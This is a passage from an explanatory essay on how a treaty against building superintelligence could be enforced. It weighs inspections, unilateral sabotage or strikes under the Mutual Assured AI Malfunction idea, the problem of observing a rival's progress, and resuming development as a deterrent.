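Every member of the council must agree to an inspection, and the first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed action over its biological weapons. The country under inspection must also accept the inspection team. The procedure would probably work best against smaller countries, unless the United States and China both thought that refusing would look like an admission of guilt.

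A country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take Protective Actions alone, without the council's approval. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Its response would have to be proportionate and aimed only at the AI project, and it couldn't occupy territory or try to change the regime.

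The attacker would publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression, and the council would review the attack afterwards. These rules are meant to stop one strike from turning into a war, but a government that had already broken the treaty might ignore them if attacked.

To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters first. The other members could still attack an AI project it started later. Scher and colleagues designed these terms with North Korea in mind, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. UN sanctions have not made it disarm.

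Scher and colleagues think that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to use limited force, such as bombing a data centre, even against a country with nuclear weapons. A leader who believed that a rival's project could kill everyone might accept a serious risk of war to stop it, but probably not if they thought the risk of catastrophe was 1%. The threat of force would therefore be most believable when governments already feared superintelligence, and they would then also be less tempted to build it.

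### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and compare it to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, while sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival succeeds, so it depends on spotting the project in time.

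"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation that begins with spying. A rival could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and the developer might mistake the damage for ordinary bugs. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants would come next, then missile strikes and, in the worst case, threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think defending data centres against attack and sabotage would be extremely difficult. No current defence protects data centres above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

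The argument for sabotage is stronger for a huge, visible project than for a hidden warehouse, because being small and hard to find protects a site better than concrete would. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, and Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor. A developer that had stored a copy of its unfinished model elsewhere could resume training once it found more chips.

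AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may not be able to see a rival's progress well enough for MAIM to work. They might miss a bid for dominance that came from a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre. DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress could also be too fast, or spread across too many laboratories, for spies to follow. A government might release false information to make its project look less advanced.

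Mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one could start a conflict. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might interpret as a race to superintelligence. If each side also feared the other was about to attack, either might attack first.

A simple calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows how serious this could be. Suppose an attack costs the attacker A, whether or not its suspicion is correct, and reliably prevents a loss of L if the rival really is close to superintelligence. If the chance of that is q, attacking is worthwhile when qL is greater than A, or

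q > A/L

If the loss L is ten times the harm a government would suffer by attacking, it should attack once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival is close. At that level of suspicion, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that wasn't close. If covert sabotage did the attacker a hundredth as much harm as L, it would be worthwhile once that chance was just over 1%. The ease of sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count in MAIM's favour, would therefore make mistaken attacks more common, though each would probably do less harm than a missile strike. As with other false alarms, frequent attacks on innocent projects would also give countries less reason to hold back.

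Iraq shows that mistaken beliefs about a state's weapons programmes can last for years. In 2001 Roberts, like many governments, treated Iraq's illegal weapons programmes as a real and serious threat. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no active programme to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these objections. It argues that governments wouldn't have to rely on spies alone, because the threat of sabotage would give them leverage to demand inspections. Inspectors could help them distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think spying on most AI companies is easy, since an unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging app could be enough. They want each side to explain its escalation steps in advance, use cyberattacks before missiles, and build large data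 centres far from cities.

They expect compute to remain a good guide to progress, and cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. AI Frontiers agrees that governments should track compute, but wants them to track algorithms, data and talent as well. The correlation is less reassuring for covert development, because a team trying to hide would look for methods that achieve more with fewer chips.

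In the longer term, AI systems might inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival complied, without revealing secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this speculative. AI Frontiers objects that such tools might arrive only after progress towards superintelligence had passed the critical point. Inspections could still help before then. If they cut the suspicion of an innocent rival from 15% to 5%, a government in the first example would no longer have reason to attack.

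### Resuming development instead

A government that catches a rival cheating can also restart its own AI programme. It can do this without a court, a coalition, proof that would convince the public, or knowledge of where the hidden project is. The table compares this response with the others.

| Response | Who has to agree | What it does to the covert project | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
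| Trade sanctions | The violator's main trading partners | Little, unless they cut off something it needs | Slow, and a great power can retaliate |
| Chip embargo | The few countries that supply chips | Stops it from growing | Leaves the existing chips running |
| Sabotage or airstrike | The attacking government | Delays or ends it | Needs a known target and risks war |
| Resuming development | The government that restarts | Nothing directly, but may stop it from gaining a decisive lead | Restarts the race for everyone |

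Resuming development is what Iklé called a restorative measure, and he thought such measures deterred weakly. Yet in Gan's model, this response alone deters cheating once the chance of detection reaches 32%, because a cheater who is caught loses an agreement worth much more than a race. If the agreement were worth 1.2 to the cheater instead of 2.5, the chance of detection would have to be 91%. Iklé's view would hold if the agreement were worth no more than a race, because even near-certain detection would then not deter cheating.

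As in Gan's model, a country that fears a race more than a rival's victory can't credibly threaten to restart development. Supporters of a long halt may have this fear, because they think anyone who builds superintelligence soon will lose control of it. For them, sabotage makes more sense than resuming development, despite the risk of war.

Resuming development would also make little sense as a response to a small violator. If a minor country hid a thousand chips, the United States and China would gain little by racing each other, and they could probably force that country to stop by acting together. The threat to resume is best suited to two great powers, because each can withstand sanctions and deter an attack, which leaves the other responses at their weakest.

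How quickly a country could resume AI training depends on what the treaty does with existing chips. The draft leaves them running in monitored data centres, so a country could return them to training within days, whether it had discovered cheating by others or wanted to cheat openly itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Governments could then no longer deter cheating by threatening a quick restart, but they would have years to try sanctions and inspections before they had to consider force.
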